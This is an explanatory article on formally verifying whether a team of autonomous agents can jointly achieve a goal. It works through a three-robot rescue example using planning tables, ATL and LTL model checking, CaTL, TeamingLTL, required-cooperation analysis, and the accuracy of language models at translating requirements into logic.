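# Verifying Whether a Team of Autonomous Agents Can Jointly Achieve a Goal

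## What it means for a team to be able to achieve a goal

Verifying joint ability means checking, before or during a mission, whether several autonomous agents can together achieve a goal that may be beyond any one of them. An agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. The team, which logicians call a coalition, is the set of agents whose joint ability is being checked. Examples include robots searching a collapsed building, satellites that together do the work of one larger craft, and software agents dividing up a job. The check requires a description of what each agent can do, a description of the goal, and a method for working out whether the agents' abilities are enough to achieve it.

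"The team can do it" has at least three meanings. It may mean that some joint plan reaches the goal if everyone cooperates and nothing interferes (the existence question). A joint plan is a set of actions assigned to team members, with the order in which they must happen. It may also mean that the team can ensure the goal whatever anyone else does (the guarantee question), or that these agents will reach the goal with the plans and programs they actually have (the outcome question). A yes to the existence question leaves the other two open, but a no means that the answer to both is also no, because a team can't reach its goal if no joint plan reaches it.

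### The rescue team

Three robots, Scout, Lifter and Carrier, must get a trapped person out of a collapsed building. Four facts describe the situation: *found* (Scout has located the person), *clear* (no rubble lies on the person), *corridor* (the way out is passable) and *out* (the person is outside). A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. At the start only *corridor* holds, and the goal is *out*. Each robot has one or two capabilities. A capability is an action the robot can perform, together with the conditions the action requires and the changes it makes to the state.

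| Agent | Action | Needs | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | search | nothing | found | nothing |
| Lifter | lift | found | clear | corridor |
| Carrier | sweep | clear | corridor | nothing |
| Carrier | carry | clear, corridor | out | nothing |

Lifting removes *corridor* because the rubble lands there. The rules for reading such a table come from automated planning. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017) gives them in set notation. An agent can perform an action in state S only if S contains everything the action needs. The next state is S′ = (S \ del) ∪ add, where del is what the action removes and add is what it adds.

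At the start, searching is the only possible move, and it leads to {found, corridor}. Lifter can then lift, which leads to {found, clear}, where the person is free but the way out is blocked. Carrier sweeps, which leads to {found, clear, corridor}, and then carries the person, which makes *out* true. The four facts allow sixteen states, and the robots can reach six of them.

Only carrying adds *out*. Carrying needs *clear*, which only lifting adds, and lifting needs *found*, which only searching adds, so every plan that works uses all three robots. Torreño and colleagues call a goal a group goal when every plan that achieves it includes actions by at least two agents. Planning software has not usually tested for this. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (2014) criticises the multi-agent planners of its day for planning with whatever agents they were given,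 without first checking whether the problem needed several agents, or how many.

### Why a plan is not a guarantee, and a guarantee is not an outcome

The four-step plan shows that a solution exists, but only under a permissive test. *Distributed Heuristic Forward Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) counts a multi-agent plan as a solution exactly when it solves the planning problem obtained by ignoring which agent performs which action. In effect, this treats the three robots as a single robot that has all four capabilities and is alone on the site.

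Suppose a digger on the neighbouring plot, outside the team, can tip rubble into the corridor. The plan still works if the digger stands idle, so the answer to the existence question is still yes. But if the digger gets a turn after every move the team makes, it can block the corridor straight after each sweep, so that Carrier, which needs *clear* and *corridor* together, never gets to carry. The team then cannot ensure the goal, in whatever order it tries things. A guarantee has to hold whether the disruption comes from an enemy, a careless neighbour or an aftershock.

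Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, make the same distinction for processors that share a memory, none of which should be permanently locked out of a memory cell. Engineers had written this requirement as a formula that asserts only that the processors can always cooperate so that a given one eventually reads and writes, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". A designer wants "adversarial possibility", which means that the processor gets access no matter what the others do. The article introduces alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for statements of this stronger kind, in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "team A can ensure".

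A guarantee means only that a winning strategy exists, where a strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. The agents must also choose the same winning strategy. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (Hawke, 2017) illustrates this with the old puzzle of two generals camped above an enemy fortress. Neither army can win alone, but a simultaneous attack is certain to succeed. The generals share the goal and know all this, but they cannot communicate and have not agreed on a time. There is a winning joint action for every possible hour of attack, so each general must guess which one the other has picked, and they cannot enforce a win, though they might get one by luck.

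ATL and its relatives nevertheless count the generals as able, because these logics require only that a suitable combination of actions exists. Hawke traces this to an unstated assumption that team members can always talk to one another. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, make a similar criticism. They conclude that a working plan is not enough for a team, since there may be several, and the team can fail if its members follow different ones. Hawke thinks it matters little whether we say that the generals lack the ability or that they have it but don't know how to use it, because either way they cannot guarantee the result. Naumov, in *Together we know how to achieve*, does distinguish the cases, noting that a strategy may exist without the team knowing how to follow it, or even that it exists. The distinction is useful to someone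 about to send robots into a building, because a team that lacks a message needs a different fix from one that lacks a tool.

A team with shared knowledge and an agreed plan can still fail because of its agents' programs. Suppose the digger has gone, so that nothing outside can interfere, and Lifter's program contains the rule "lift whenever *found* holds". After Carrier has swept the corridor, *found* still holds, so Lifter lifts again and drops more rubble there. If Lifter's turn always comes between Carrier's sweep and its carry, the run goes search, lift, sweep, lift, sweep, lift, and so on, and the person never gets out. The team fails even though the answer to both the existence and guarantee questions is yes.

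Software on spacecraft has itself failed. Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, mention Remote Agent, which controlled the probe Deep Space 1 autonomously. It deadlocked in flight, meaning that parts of the program were waiting for one another, but the mission finished successfully. They also cite DART, a trial of autonomous rendezvous in orbit, which failed for reasons that were unclear when they wrote.

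### Models, formulas and model checking

Answering each of the three questions requires a model, a mathematical description of the possible states of the agents and their surroundings and of how joint actions change those states. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, every player picks a move at each step, and the combination of moves determines the next state. The players are the team members and anything else that can affect what happens, such as the digger. A run is an endless sequence of states, each reached from the previous one by some combination of moves.

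Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for stating what a continuously running system must do, is a language for statements about a single run. The formula

F out

reads aloud as "eventually, out": at some moment of the run, the person is outside. Its companion G means "always". A system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do, and this makes LTL a strict judge. The bare capability table fails F out, because nothing in the table stops Scout from searching for ever. Once the model also contains the robots' programs, many of those idle runs disappear, and F out becomes the outcome question in exact form.

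LTL cannot directly express the existence question, which concerns *some* run. Branching-time logics can, because they can express both "on some run" and "on every run". The ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operator of Alur and colleagues covers both, along with the cases in between. If team A contains every player, "A can ensure the goal" means "some run reaches the goal". If A is empty, it means "every run reaches the goal". The three questions therefore differ in how many of the choices the team can still make. The team makes all of them for existence, only its own for a guarantee, and none for the outcome, because the programs have already made them.

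*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) defines model checking as automatically testing whether a model with finitely many states meets a requirement written in temporal logic. The test is exhaustive, and if the requirement fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. For Lifter's careless rule, the counterexample would be the endless alternation of sweeping and lifting. A field trial might easily miss that run, because Carrier might happen to be quick that day and carry the person outside before Lifter's next turn. This is one reason to take seriously the conclusion of *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

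Exhaustive search scales poorly because every additional fact doubles the number of conceivable states. The rescue team's four facts give sixteen states, and thirty facts would give more than a billion. On their basic models, where every player sees the whole state, Alur and colleagues can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the model, but that size is typically exponential in the length of the model's description.

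The other limit is that the checker examines a model rather than the real rubble. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) studied a pair of rescue robots much like Scout and Lifter, one searching a grid for a buried person and one removing debris. They checked the robots' actual programs rather than a separate model of them, which is slower but removes one gap between the model and reality. Their result for the pair still depends on an assumption, and it concerns the robots' beliefs. If every message from the searching robot arrives, then whenever that robot believes it has found the person, the lifting robot will eventually believe the person is free. To show that the searching robot actually finds the person, they also had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays put. Without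 that last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. One of their aims was to state such assumptions explicitly, which seems better than leaving them hidden in the model.

### Where the subject comes from

The needs-adds-removes format goes back to STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 planning model. Planning by several agents began with systems such as Corkill's Distributed NOAH (1979) and grew in the 1990s, although Torreño and colleagues judge that most work in that decade focused on coordinating agents and little on forming collective plans. In 2008 Brafman and Domshlak gave each agent its own set of STRIPS actions. Their model, MA-STRIPS, became the usual starting point, and a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners renewed interest in it. Meanwhile, theorists of teamwork were asking what makes a group a team. In *On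 Acting Together* (1990), Levesque, Cohen and Nunes argued that simultaneous, coordinated individual actions are not joint action unless the members also track, and care about, how the group effort as a whole is going. Tambe's STEAM (1997) implemented teamwork in working software, using the levels of a plan hierarchy to coordinate the agents.

The logical approach starts from model checking, which Clarke and Emerson and, separately, Queille and Sifakis introduced in the early 1980s. Alur and colleagues presented a first version of ATL in 1997, and Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, turned an idea from voting theory into a logic of what coalitions can guarantee. Ghaderi and colleagues then included coordination inside the team in the definition of ability, and Liu, Liang and Liu (2023), in *Epistemic JAADL*, extended this work to agents with false beliefs in a form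 that a computer can check. Verification of robots and agent programs developed in a neighbouring field, much of it in Liverpool and at NASA. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues includes three robots carrying an object to a goal area, and robots that exchange LTL specifications when they meet and check whether all of them can be satisfied together. ATL is still used for these purposes, for instance in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Agents built on language models have so far received less attention. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes formal verification as well established for classical multi-agent systems, but reports no earlier work that applies it to whether language-model agents keep to a negotiation protocol. Its own tool checks individual messages as they pass, which takes much less computation than searching all possible states but also proves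 much less.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work and could settle the question soonest. Someone first has to write down the agents' capabilities and the goal, since every later answer depends on that description. The next step is to check whether any joint plan reaches the goal when all the agents cooperate fully. If none does, no strategy or program will either, and the team needs another member or another tool. If a plan exists, the next step is to check whether outside interference could stop it, and then whether the members know enough to carry it out, because a robot can't use a strategy if it can't tell when to apply it.

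After that, the agents exchange their plans, and someone checks them for conflicts. Deadlines, battery limits and actions that sometimes fail are added to the model at this stage, which makes it much larger. Deadlines and battery limits can rule out plans, but they can't make a failing plan work. The remaining plans must also keep the group and each member within safety limits. If the model is too large to search as a whole, the agents can divide the check among themselves. The last step is to check the agents' programs, both before deployment and while the team is running.

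## Describing the agents' capabilities and the team's goal

The action format in the rescue team's table works well for questions about the order of actions, because one action's effects can satisfy the next one's conditions. It leaves out how long an action takes, how often it fails, and anything else that isn't recorded as a fact. The table has no fact for where a robot is, so in the model Carrier can sweep the corridor while it is in the car park. Adding positions solves this, but if each of the three robots can be in any of ten places, the number of conceivable states rises from 16 to 16,000.

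Another format is an automaton, a set of states with the permitted moves between them. Fang and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *High-Level, Collaborative Task Planning Grammar and Execution for Heterogeneous Agents*, describe each capability of a farm robot as an automaton and give every move a cost. The whole robot is the product of its capabilities, so its state consists of one state from each, and at every step each capability makes one of its permitted moves. One of their robots can point its sensors at region B, C or D, but has to pass through C to turn from B to D. Automata describe such restrictions well, but they describe the robot's surroundings less well. The fact *pickup* records that the arm is picking up soil, but nothing records what happens to the soil afterwards. The product also treats the capabilities as independent, so if the arm swings in front of the camera, the photograph still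 counts as taken. The number of states in the product grows quickly, since capabilities with five, four and three states make a robot with sixty.

The coarsest description of a capability is a label such as "camera". Capability Temporal Logic (CaTL), a language for giving tasks to large mixed teams, uses these labels. *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams* (Leahy, Jones and Vasile, 2020) defines an agent only by its starting place and its set of labels. Scout would have the label *search*, Lifter *lift*, and Carrier both *sweep* and *carry*. Planning software can then count the robots with each label in each place, which is much less work than following every robot's behaviour.

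But a label has no conditions or effects, so this description doesn't show that lifting blocks the corridor or that searching comes first. Whoever writes the goal has to specify the order in it. A robot with two labels also counts towards both at once. If a task calls for one sweeper and one carrier, Carrier meets both requirements alone, even if it has only one pair of arms.

The action table is the best choice for the rescue team because the difficulty is that one action can undo the conditions for another. Labels would suit fifty search robots spread over a city, where the main question is whether enough robots of the right kind are in the right district.

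### Actions that need company

Suppose that a concrete beam lies on the trapped person and that Lifter can't raise it alone. It is safer to describe the lift as a single joint action, which Lifter and Carrier perform in the same step, than as two separate actions. If one action added *left end up*, another added *right end up*, and the person were free once both facts held, Lifter could raise one end, walk round and raise the other. A fact in this format stays true until some action removes it, so the check would wrongly show that one robot can lift the beam. The models of Alur and colleagues can represent the joint action, since "both push" can lead to a different state from "one pushes".

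Agents also have to coordinate to act in the same step. In Fang and Kress-Gazit's framework, the robots do this by communicating and waiting for one another, so every robot must be able to wait in any state. This is reasonable for a tracked vehicle but not for an aircraft that can't hover. Labels are less suited to describing joint action. A task can require two lifting robots in a room, but this guarantees only that both are there. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) describes a richer version of CaTL that counts how many agents each satisfy some condition. Because the condition can concern only one agent at a time, a task still can't require that two particular agents hold the same beam.

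Some capabilities exist only in company. Berlind, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Capability Augmentation for Heterogeneous Dynamic Teaming with Temporal Logic Tasks*, start from a ground robot that must stay dry but can cross water if a flying robot carries it. They write the condition on where the ground robot may be as

⟨not water, {carry, 1}, {wheels, 1}⟩

The robot meets this condition if its place has no water, or if the place contains at least one other robot that can carry and no other robot with wheels. Other wheeled robots are excluded because the flying robot can take only one passenger, so it may be busy carrying one of them. The condition is deliberately cautious, so two flying robots and two ground robots over the same stretch of water fail it, even though there is a carrier for each ground robot. A ground robot can also help the flying robot, which may upload its pictures through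 the ground robot's wireless link instead of travelling to an upload point.

In each of thirty trials with one flying robot and two ground robots, all three completed their tasks. Without the shared capabilities, the planner could find a solution for only two of the three. Searching the extra possibilities took longer, averaging 5.43 seconds compared with 0.41 seconds without sharing. With five robots, the average rose to 67.81 seconds.

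Berlind and colleagues argue that CaTL and its richer version, CaTL+, handle such cases badly. Both languages can require two robots to be in places labelled "water", but they can require the robots to be in the same one only if someone lists every such place. The new notation covers only help between robots in the same place, so unlike CaTL+, it can't express that a flying robot must inspect a bridge before the ground robots use it. It also assumes that collaboration doesn't change how the robots move, which is doubtful for a drone with a passenger hanging from it.

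### Goals that name no one

The rescue team's goal, *out*, mentions no robot. People may be tempted to name robots in longer goals, as in "Scout films the stairwell while Lifter works in the cellar". If Scout then breaks down, a spare robot with the same camera can't replace it until someone rewrites the goal.

CaTL avoids names by building goals from tasks. A task (d, π, cp) has a duration d, a place label π, and a list cp of how many agents with each capability it needs. It holds from time t if, at every moment τ from t until just before t + d, in every place q with the label π, and for every capability c on the list,

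n(q, c, τ) ≥ cp(c)

where n(q, c, τ) is the number of agents with capability c in place q at time τ. Take the task (5, cellar, {lift: 1, camera: 2}), with time in minutes. Writing F[0,20) in front of it means that, starting at some moment in the first twenty minutes, the cellar contains at least one lifting robot and two cameras for five minutes. Any robots with those labels will do. The phrase "in every place" is easy to overlook: if the label "cellar" covers two rooms, each room needs its own lifting robot and its own two cameras.

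Leahy and colleagues also use the inequality to measure slack. They subtract the number of agents needed from the number present and take the smallest result over all the required capabilities, places and moments. With four cameras and one lifting robot in the cellar, the differences are 2 and 0, so the slack is 0. *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2025) describes slack as the number of agents the team can lose and still meet the goal. In the example, the team could lose a camera but not the lifting robot.

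CaTL as Leahy and colleagues define it has "and", "or" and time-bounded versions of "eventually", "always" and "until", but it has no "not", so it can't set an upper limit on the number of agents. CaTL+ has negation, so "no more than m" can be written as "not at least m + 1". *CatlNet* (2022) uses such a limit for a bridge that can bear only one ground vehicle. *An Iterative Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Route Planning with Resource Transportation Uncertainty* (2025) extends CaTL differently, adding to each task the amount of each resource that must be at the location. A rescue goal could then require stretchers as well as robots.

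Describing a goal by counting agents requires the writer to decide how many there should be, even when one robot could do the work of two. Fang and Kress-Gazit use bindings instead. A binding is a number attached to part of the goal, and the same agent or agents must carry out all parts with the same number. One of their goals requires robots with bindings 2 and 3 to take moisture and ultraviolet measurements in region B while a robot with binding 1 picks up soil in region A. One robot may hold both 2 and 3 if it has the sensors, or two robots may share them.

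The position of "not" changes the formula's meaning. (¬corridor)¹ means that every robot with binding 1 is out of the corridor, while ¬(corridor¹) means only that at least one of them is out. If three robots share the binding, the second formula still holds when two of them are in the corridor, blocking the way out.

### TeamingLTL

*Teaming Linear Temporal Logic* (Fawcett and Konidaris, 2026) adds teams to LTL itself. In its language, TeamingLTL, a fact such as *film* means that at least one agent is filming, and ¬film means that none is. Four operators control which agents may make the facts true. In the table, m(i, g) is an extra fact meaning that agent i belongs to group g, and φ(i) is the formula φ with every fact in it tied to agent i.

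| Operator | Meaning | In ordinary LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Group, [ψ] | a separate group achieves ψ | m(i, g) for at least one i, and ψ within g |
| Count, cψ | c separate groups each achieve ψ | [ψ] ∧ … ∧ [ψ], c times |
| Single agent, Aφ | one agent satisfies all of φ | m(i, g) ∧ φ(i) for at least one i |
| Every agent, Eφ | each agent in the group satisfies φ | m(i, g) → φ(i) for every i |

The translation replaces each operator in the formula with its LTL version. It then adds three rules that hold at all times: every agent belongs to the outermost group, every member of an inner group also belongs to the group around it, and side-by-side groups share no agents.

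Suppose that Scout can film and relay radio signals, and that no other robot can do either. In [film] ∧ [relay], the first bracket requires a member of some group g to film, so Scout must be in g. The second requires a member of another group h to relay, so Scout must also be in h. The third rule forbids Scout from being in both groups, so the formula fails. Satisfying it would take two robots, one in each group. In [film] ∧ relay, relay is outside the brackets, so any agent in the outermost group may do it. Scout can film as the only member of g and relay as a member of the whole team, so one robot is enough.

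This difference is easy to miss in Fawcett and Konidaris's emergency dispatch example. For a major traffic accident, the goal calls for the team [3 police ∧ ambulance ∧ fire]. Under the definitions, only the three police agents have to come from separate groups, so three agents would be enough if one of them could serve as police, ambulance and fire crew at once. The team needs five agents only because a rule elsewhere in the model gives each agent a single role.

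A group must also have at least one member. Without that condition, an empty group would satisfy [¬film], since it contains nobody who films.

Fawcett and Konidaris illustrate a complete check with a shop that has six cashiers and must always keep four lanes open, a goal written in TeamingLTL as "always 4 *working*". Two cashiers want their break at the start of the shift, one after an hour, and three after two hours. The check fails because three simultaneous breaks leave only three lanes open. It passes if one of those three cashiers instead takes a break three and a half hours into the shift.

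A short TeamingLTL formula can translate into a very large LTL formula. With n agents and operators nested d deep, the translation can multiply the number of terms by a factor on the order of nᵈ, which is a thousand for ten agents and three levels. Fawcett and Konidaris could generate controllers for up to eight agents before the computation took too long. Putting "not" in front of a TeamingLTL formula leaves the membership rules unchanged. A checker that looks for violations therefore has to negate the finished LTL translation, and the program under test has to report which group each agent is in at each step. Otherwise, the checker can mistake valid runs for invalid ones and vice versa.

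### How descriptions go wrong

Overstating what a team member can do is riskier than understating it. If the table overstates Lifter's capabilities, the check may wrongly report that the team can succeed, and the team goes into the building. Understating them may lead someone to bring a robot that wasn't needed, because the check reports that the team can't succeed when it could. When in doubt, it's safer to describe the weaker capability. For anything outside the team, such as the digger, it's safer to describe the stronger one, because a guarantee against an understated opponent may not hold against the real one.

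Forgetting to list an action's side effect overstates what the agents can do. If the table omitted that lifting removes *corridor*, for example, the checker would return a plan to search, lift and carry. The plan would be correct according to the table, but in the real building Carrier would arrive at a blocked corridor.

A single wrong symbol can be enough. Fawcett and Konidaris describe a recycling robot with some twenty LTL rules, and one of them is meant to stop it from dropping things where something already lies. As printed, it reads

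G((drop box ∨ drop can) → (¬drop can ∧ ¬drop box))

so whenever the robot drops something, it drops nothing. The only way to obey is never to drop anything, which would make recycling impossible. The left-hand side was presumably meant to be about sensing a box or a can, and since the robots in the demonstrations do drop their cans, the slip may exist only in the printed version. A checker would have accepted the rule as it stands, because it is a perfectly well-formed formula.

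Agents' descriptions of themselves deserve particular suspicion. Agents built on language models can publish a capability card, a file that lists what the agent offers, to help other agents decide whether to give it work. An entry such as "reviews contracts" is a label in CaTL's sense, with no conditions, side effects or success rate. It reflects what the developer or the agent believes, or wants others to believe. Until someone else has tested the entry, it is sensible to treat it as an assumption and to report any positive result as depending on it.

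A goal can also fail by being too easy to satisfy. "Whenever Scout finds someone, that person eventually gets out" is true of a team that never searches. In CaTL, a task holds if every place with its label has enough robots, so if a misspelled label matches no place, the task holds with no robots at all. A duration of zero has the same effect in Leahy and colleagues' definition, because the robots then never have to be present. The 2025 version with resources requires a duration of at least one time step.

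### Language models as translators

Most people who know a collapsed building don't know temporal logic, so they might use a language model to translate their requirements into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies this step as the bottleneck in verifying LLM agents. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language were correct in meaning. A checker using a wrong translation can report no violation for an unsafe plan, which the survey calls false assurance.

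*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could read a description of a puzzle, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, and write its starting state and goal in PDDL, the standard language for planning software. A program turned each answer and the reference solution into graphs, filled in facts that the goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 per cent were readable PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve. Only 24.8 per cent described the right problem, so checking just whether a plan existed would have accepted most of the wrong answers.

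The survey's range combines two different results. GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent without worked examples, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2 per cent, the best result of all, after training on the task. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Many of the errors also came from using the conventions of another version of the puzzle, such as declaring types of object, rather than from misunderstanding the request. However, the models were given the actions, so the test didn't cover writing down what each action needs, adds and removes, which is where side effects get forgotten.

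More recent models do better on a narrower task. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 218 of 1,100 requirements that two experts had written and translated into ATL or its extension ATL*. GPT-5.4 got 69 per cent right without examples and 86 per cent, the best result, with a few examples in the prompt. A much smaller open model, Qwen-Coder-7B, reached 84 per cent after training on the task. The requirements were mostly single sentences, whereas the puzzle descriptions could contain dozens of facts, so the difference in scores between the two studies doesn't measure progress.

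The scores are uncertain because the same requirement can have many correct translations. When an answer didn't match the reference exactly, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether it meant the same. Llama agreed with human experts on 82 per cent of the answers they both assessed. When GPT-5.4 was the judge instead, the score for its own translations fell from 86 to 63 per cent, mainly because it rejected harmless changes in the names of facts.

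Some requirements have no single correct translation. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can ensure its own safety, whatever the others do, or that the rovers can keep one another safe by working together. If one rover can push another into a pit, the first reading may be false even if the second is true. Aruta and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it gave both readings. Someone preparing a real mission has to ask whoever wrote the requirement which reading they meant.

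### Testing a description before relying on it

Several tests need only the model and a checker. One test checks whether each action occurs in at least one run. It would have exposed the recycling robot's faulty rule, since no run contains a drop. Another test deletes the actions one at a time and repeats the check. With the correct rescue table, the team has no plan if any one of the four actions is deleted. If *lift* lacks its side effect, deleting *sweep* doesn't change the result, which should raise suspicion because the rubble has to land somewhere.

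A quick way to test the goal is to replace the team with robots that do nothing. If the goal still holds, the team can achieve it without acting, which may be right for "no robot enters the room with the gas leak" but is wrong for a rescue. A rule of the form "whenever p, then q" also needs a check that p can happen, and each place label should apply to as many places as its author intended. It also helps to have the checker produce one run that satisfies the goal and one that violates it, and to show both to someone who knows the site but not the logic. Even if they can't read the formula, they can notice when a run that satisfies it leaves the casualty in the stairwell.

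Translations by language models need all of these tests, and it helps to compare them with a second, independent translation. If the two differ, at least one is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous. Agreement is less conclusive, because two models can misread the requirement in the same way. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that prompt the user to clarify ambiguous wording or that split a long requirement into parts. Both methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them.

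Tests on the model can't show that Lifter can actually lift what the table says it can. A tester has to put the robot in a state that meets the action's conditions, let it act, and compare every fact afterwards with the state the table predicts. Checking only the intended effect would confirm that the person is free but miss the rubble in the corridor. The number of trials also matters, because a robot that fails one time in ten still has about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding thirty times in a row. Even thirty straight successes therefore don't rule out a failure rate that would matter in a rescue.

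## Checking whether the combined capabilities suffice

The existence question assumes full cooperation and no interference, and this section also assumes that every agent knows the whole state. Even under these conditions, answering the question exactly can require searching a huge number of states. A much quicker test, run first, can sometimes show that the team cannot achieve the goal.

### A quick test that ignores removals

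The quick test solves a simplified problem, which planning researchers call the delete relaxation, where actions add facts but never remove any. It starts with the set of facts that hold at the beginning and adds the facts produced by every action whose preconditions are all in the set, repeating this until nothing new appears. If the goal is missing from the final set, the team can't succeed. Finding the goal there doesn't prove that the team can, because the test ignores the facts that actions remove.

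Suppose that Carrier's brush has broken, so the rescue table no longer contains *sweep*. The team can't get the person out, but it still passes the test. The set starts with *corridor*. Searching adds *found*, lifting then adds *clear*, and carrying adds *out* in the third round. The team passes because the test ignores the rubble that lifting drops in the corridor. An exact search finds only three reachable states: {corridor}, {found, corridor} and {found, clear}. In the last state, the robots can only search or lift again, which changes nothing.

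A negative result is more useful. If Lifter stays behind, the set stops growing at *corridor* and *found*, and *clear* never appears. This proves that no plan exists and shows what the team lacks. The proof is reliable because a fact can hold during a real run only if it held at the start or some action added it, and the test includes every such action. This reasoning works only if actions require facts to be present, not absent. If an action requires the corridor to be blocked, the table should have a separate fact *blocked*, which lifting adds and sweeping removes.

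The test is quick because every round except the last adds at least one fact. With 30 facts it takes at most 31 rounds, while an exact search might have to visit more than a billion states.

The exact search lists the starting state, then every state one action away, then every new state two actions away, and so on. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of new states. With *sweep* back in the table, it finds the four-step plan, which is the shortest possible because the search covers states in order of distance. If it continues past the goal, it finds the last of the six reachable states, in which Lifter has lifted again after the rescue and blocked the corridor behind everyone. A model checker can do the same job by checking G ¬out, "the person is never outside", on a model in which the robots may take any available action. If the property is false, the counterexample it returns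 is a plan that gets the person outside.

### Teams whose members rarely affect one another

Exact search treats the team as one large machine, which seems wasteful if the agents mostly work independently. In *From One to Many*, Brafman and Domshlak worked out how much this independence helps in multi-agent STRIPS, their model that lists each agent's actions separately.

A fact is private to an agent if no other agent's actions need, add or remove it. An action is private if it involves only facts private to the agent that performs it. All other facts and actions are public. All four actions in the rescue table are public, since each involves something that another robot needs or changes. If the table also recorded positions, Carrier's drive from the car park to the stairwell would be private, as long as no other robot's actions depended on where Carrier was. The drive would be public if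 the stairwell were too narrow for two robots, because another robot could then enter only when Carrier was not there.

The interaction graph has an arrow from one agent to another if an action of the former adds or removes something that an action of the latter needs. For the rescue team, it is a chain:

Scout → Lifter → Carrier

Brafman and Domshlak's algorithm plans only the public actions jointly. It allows each agent at most δ of them, starting with δ = 1, and chooses which ones each agent performs and their order across the team. It then checks that some agent supplies every public condition in time, that no agent removes it before it is used, and that each agent can fill the gaps with its own private actions. If no choice passes, the algorithm raises δ by one and tries again. The rescue team fails at δ = 1 because Carrier has to both sweep and carry. At δ = 2, the algorithm finds the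 usual four steps.

The time this takes is at most on the order of

f(I) · exp(δ) + exp(δω)

where exp stands for exponential growth. I is the cost of planning for the hardest single agent, and f accounts for the extra work of fitting that agent's plan around its public actions. Here δ is the smallest limit at which a plan exists, and ω is the tree-width of a graph of the team, a measure of how tightly connected it is. A chain, or any tree, has tree-width 1. If every agent affects every other, tree-width grows in step with the size of the team.

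The number of agents still matters, but it isn't in an exponent by itself. In a team of k agents, an agent with a public actions can choose and order up to δ of them in

Σ C(kδ, d) · aᵈ, for d from 1 to δ

ways, where C(kδ, d) is the number of ways to pick d places out of kδ. With two public actions and δ = 2, this gives 72 ways in a team of three and 7,200 in a team of thirty. A team ten times as large gives each agent a hundred times as many options, which is manageable. If the task requires δ = 6, an agent in the team of thirty has about 2.8 trillion.

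A loosely connected team is one whose members each need only a few public actions and affect only a few of the others. Brafman and Domshlak give the example of planetary rovers, which spend most of their time on private actions such as driving, warming up devices and calibrating instruments. The rovers' plans can be very long without making coordination harder. Two robots that pass a stretcher back and forth twenty times are a small but tightly connected team.

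In the basic algorithm, ω is the tree-width of the interaction graph with an added link between any two agents that affect the same third agent, so ten scouts reporting to one lifter are all linked to one another. Brafman and Domshlak remove these added links by making each agent name who will supply each condition it needs, and when. The scouts and the lifter then form a star, with tree-width 1. Each agent has more options to consider, but the saving can be exponential in the size of the team.

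The bound is for the worst case, and it helps little if one agent's own planning problem is already about as large as the whole team's. Brafman and Domshlak concede that it is probably better in that case to treat the team as a single agent. The journal version, *On the complexity of planning for agent teams* (2013), also applies the method to a difficult single-agent problem by splitting it among several imaginary agents.

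A more awkward limitation for verification is that the algorithm keeps raising δ forever if no plan exists. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so the algorithm could stop when δ reaches the number of conceivable states minus one. That limit is 15 for the rescue team, but more than a billion for a problem with thirty facts. In practice, showing that no plan exists requires the quick test or an exact search.

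### When one agent would be enough

Even if the team can reach the goal, one member may be able to reach it alone. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, define a problem as requiring cooperation if the team can solve it but no member can solve it alone. If one member can, the others may still save time, but they don't affect whether the goal is reachable.

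The obvious way to find out whether a goal requires cooperation is to check whether each agent can achieve it alone, which may be as hard as planning in general. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all of them in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether cooperation is required is equally hard, even when the team is known to be able to achieve the goal.

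Their proof turns any planning problem for one robot into a question about whether cooperation is required. It starts with a problem for Lifter alone and adds a helper whose only action achieves the goal immediately. That action needs a signal that only Lifter can give, and Lifter can give it at the start. The two robots can therefore always succeed together, and the helper always needs Lifter. This means the new problem requires cooperation exactly when Lifter can't solve the original one alone. A fast test for required cooperation would therefore also be a fast test for whether a single robot has a plan.

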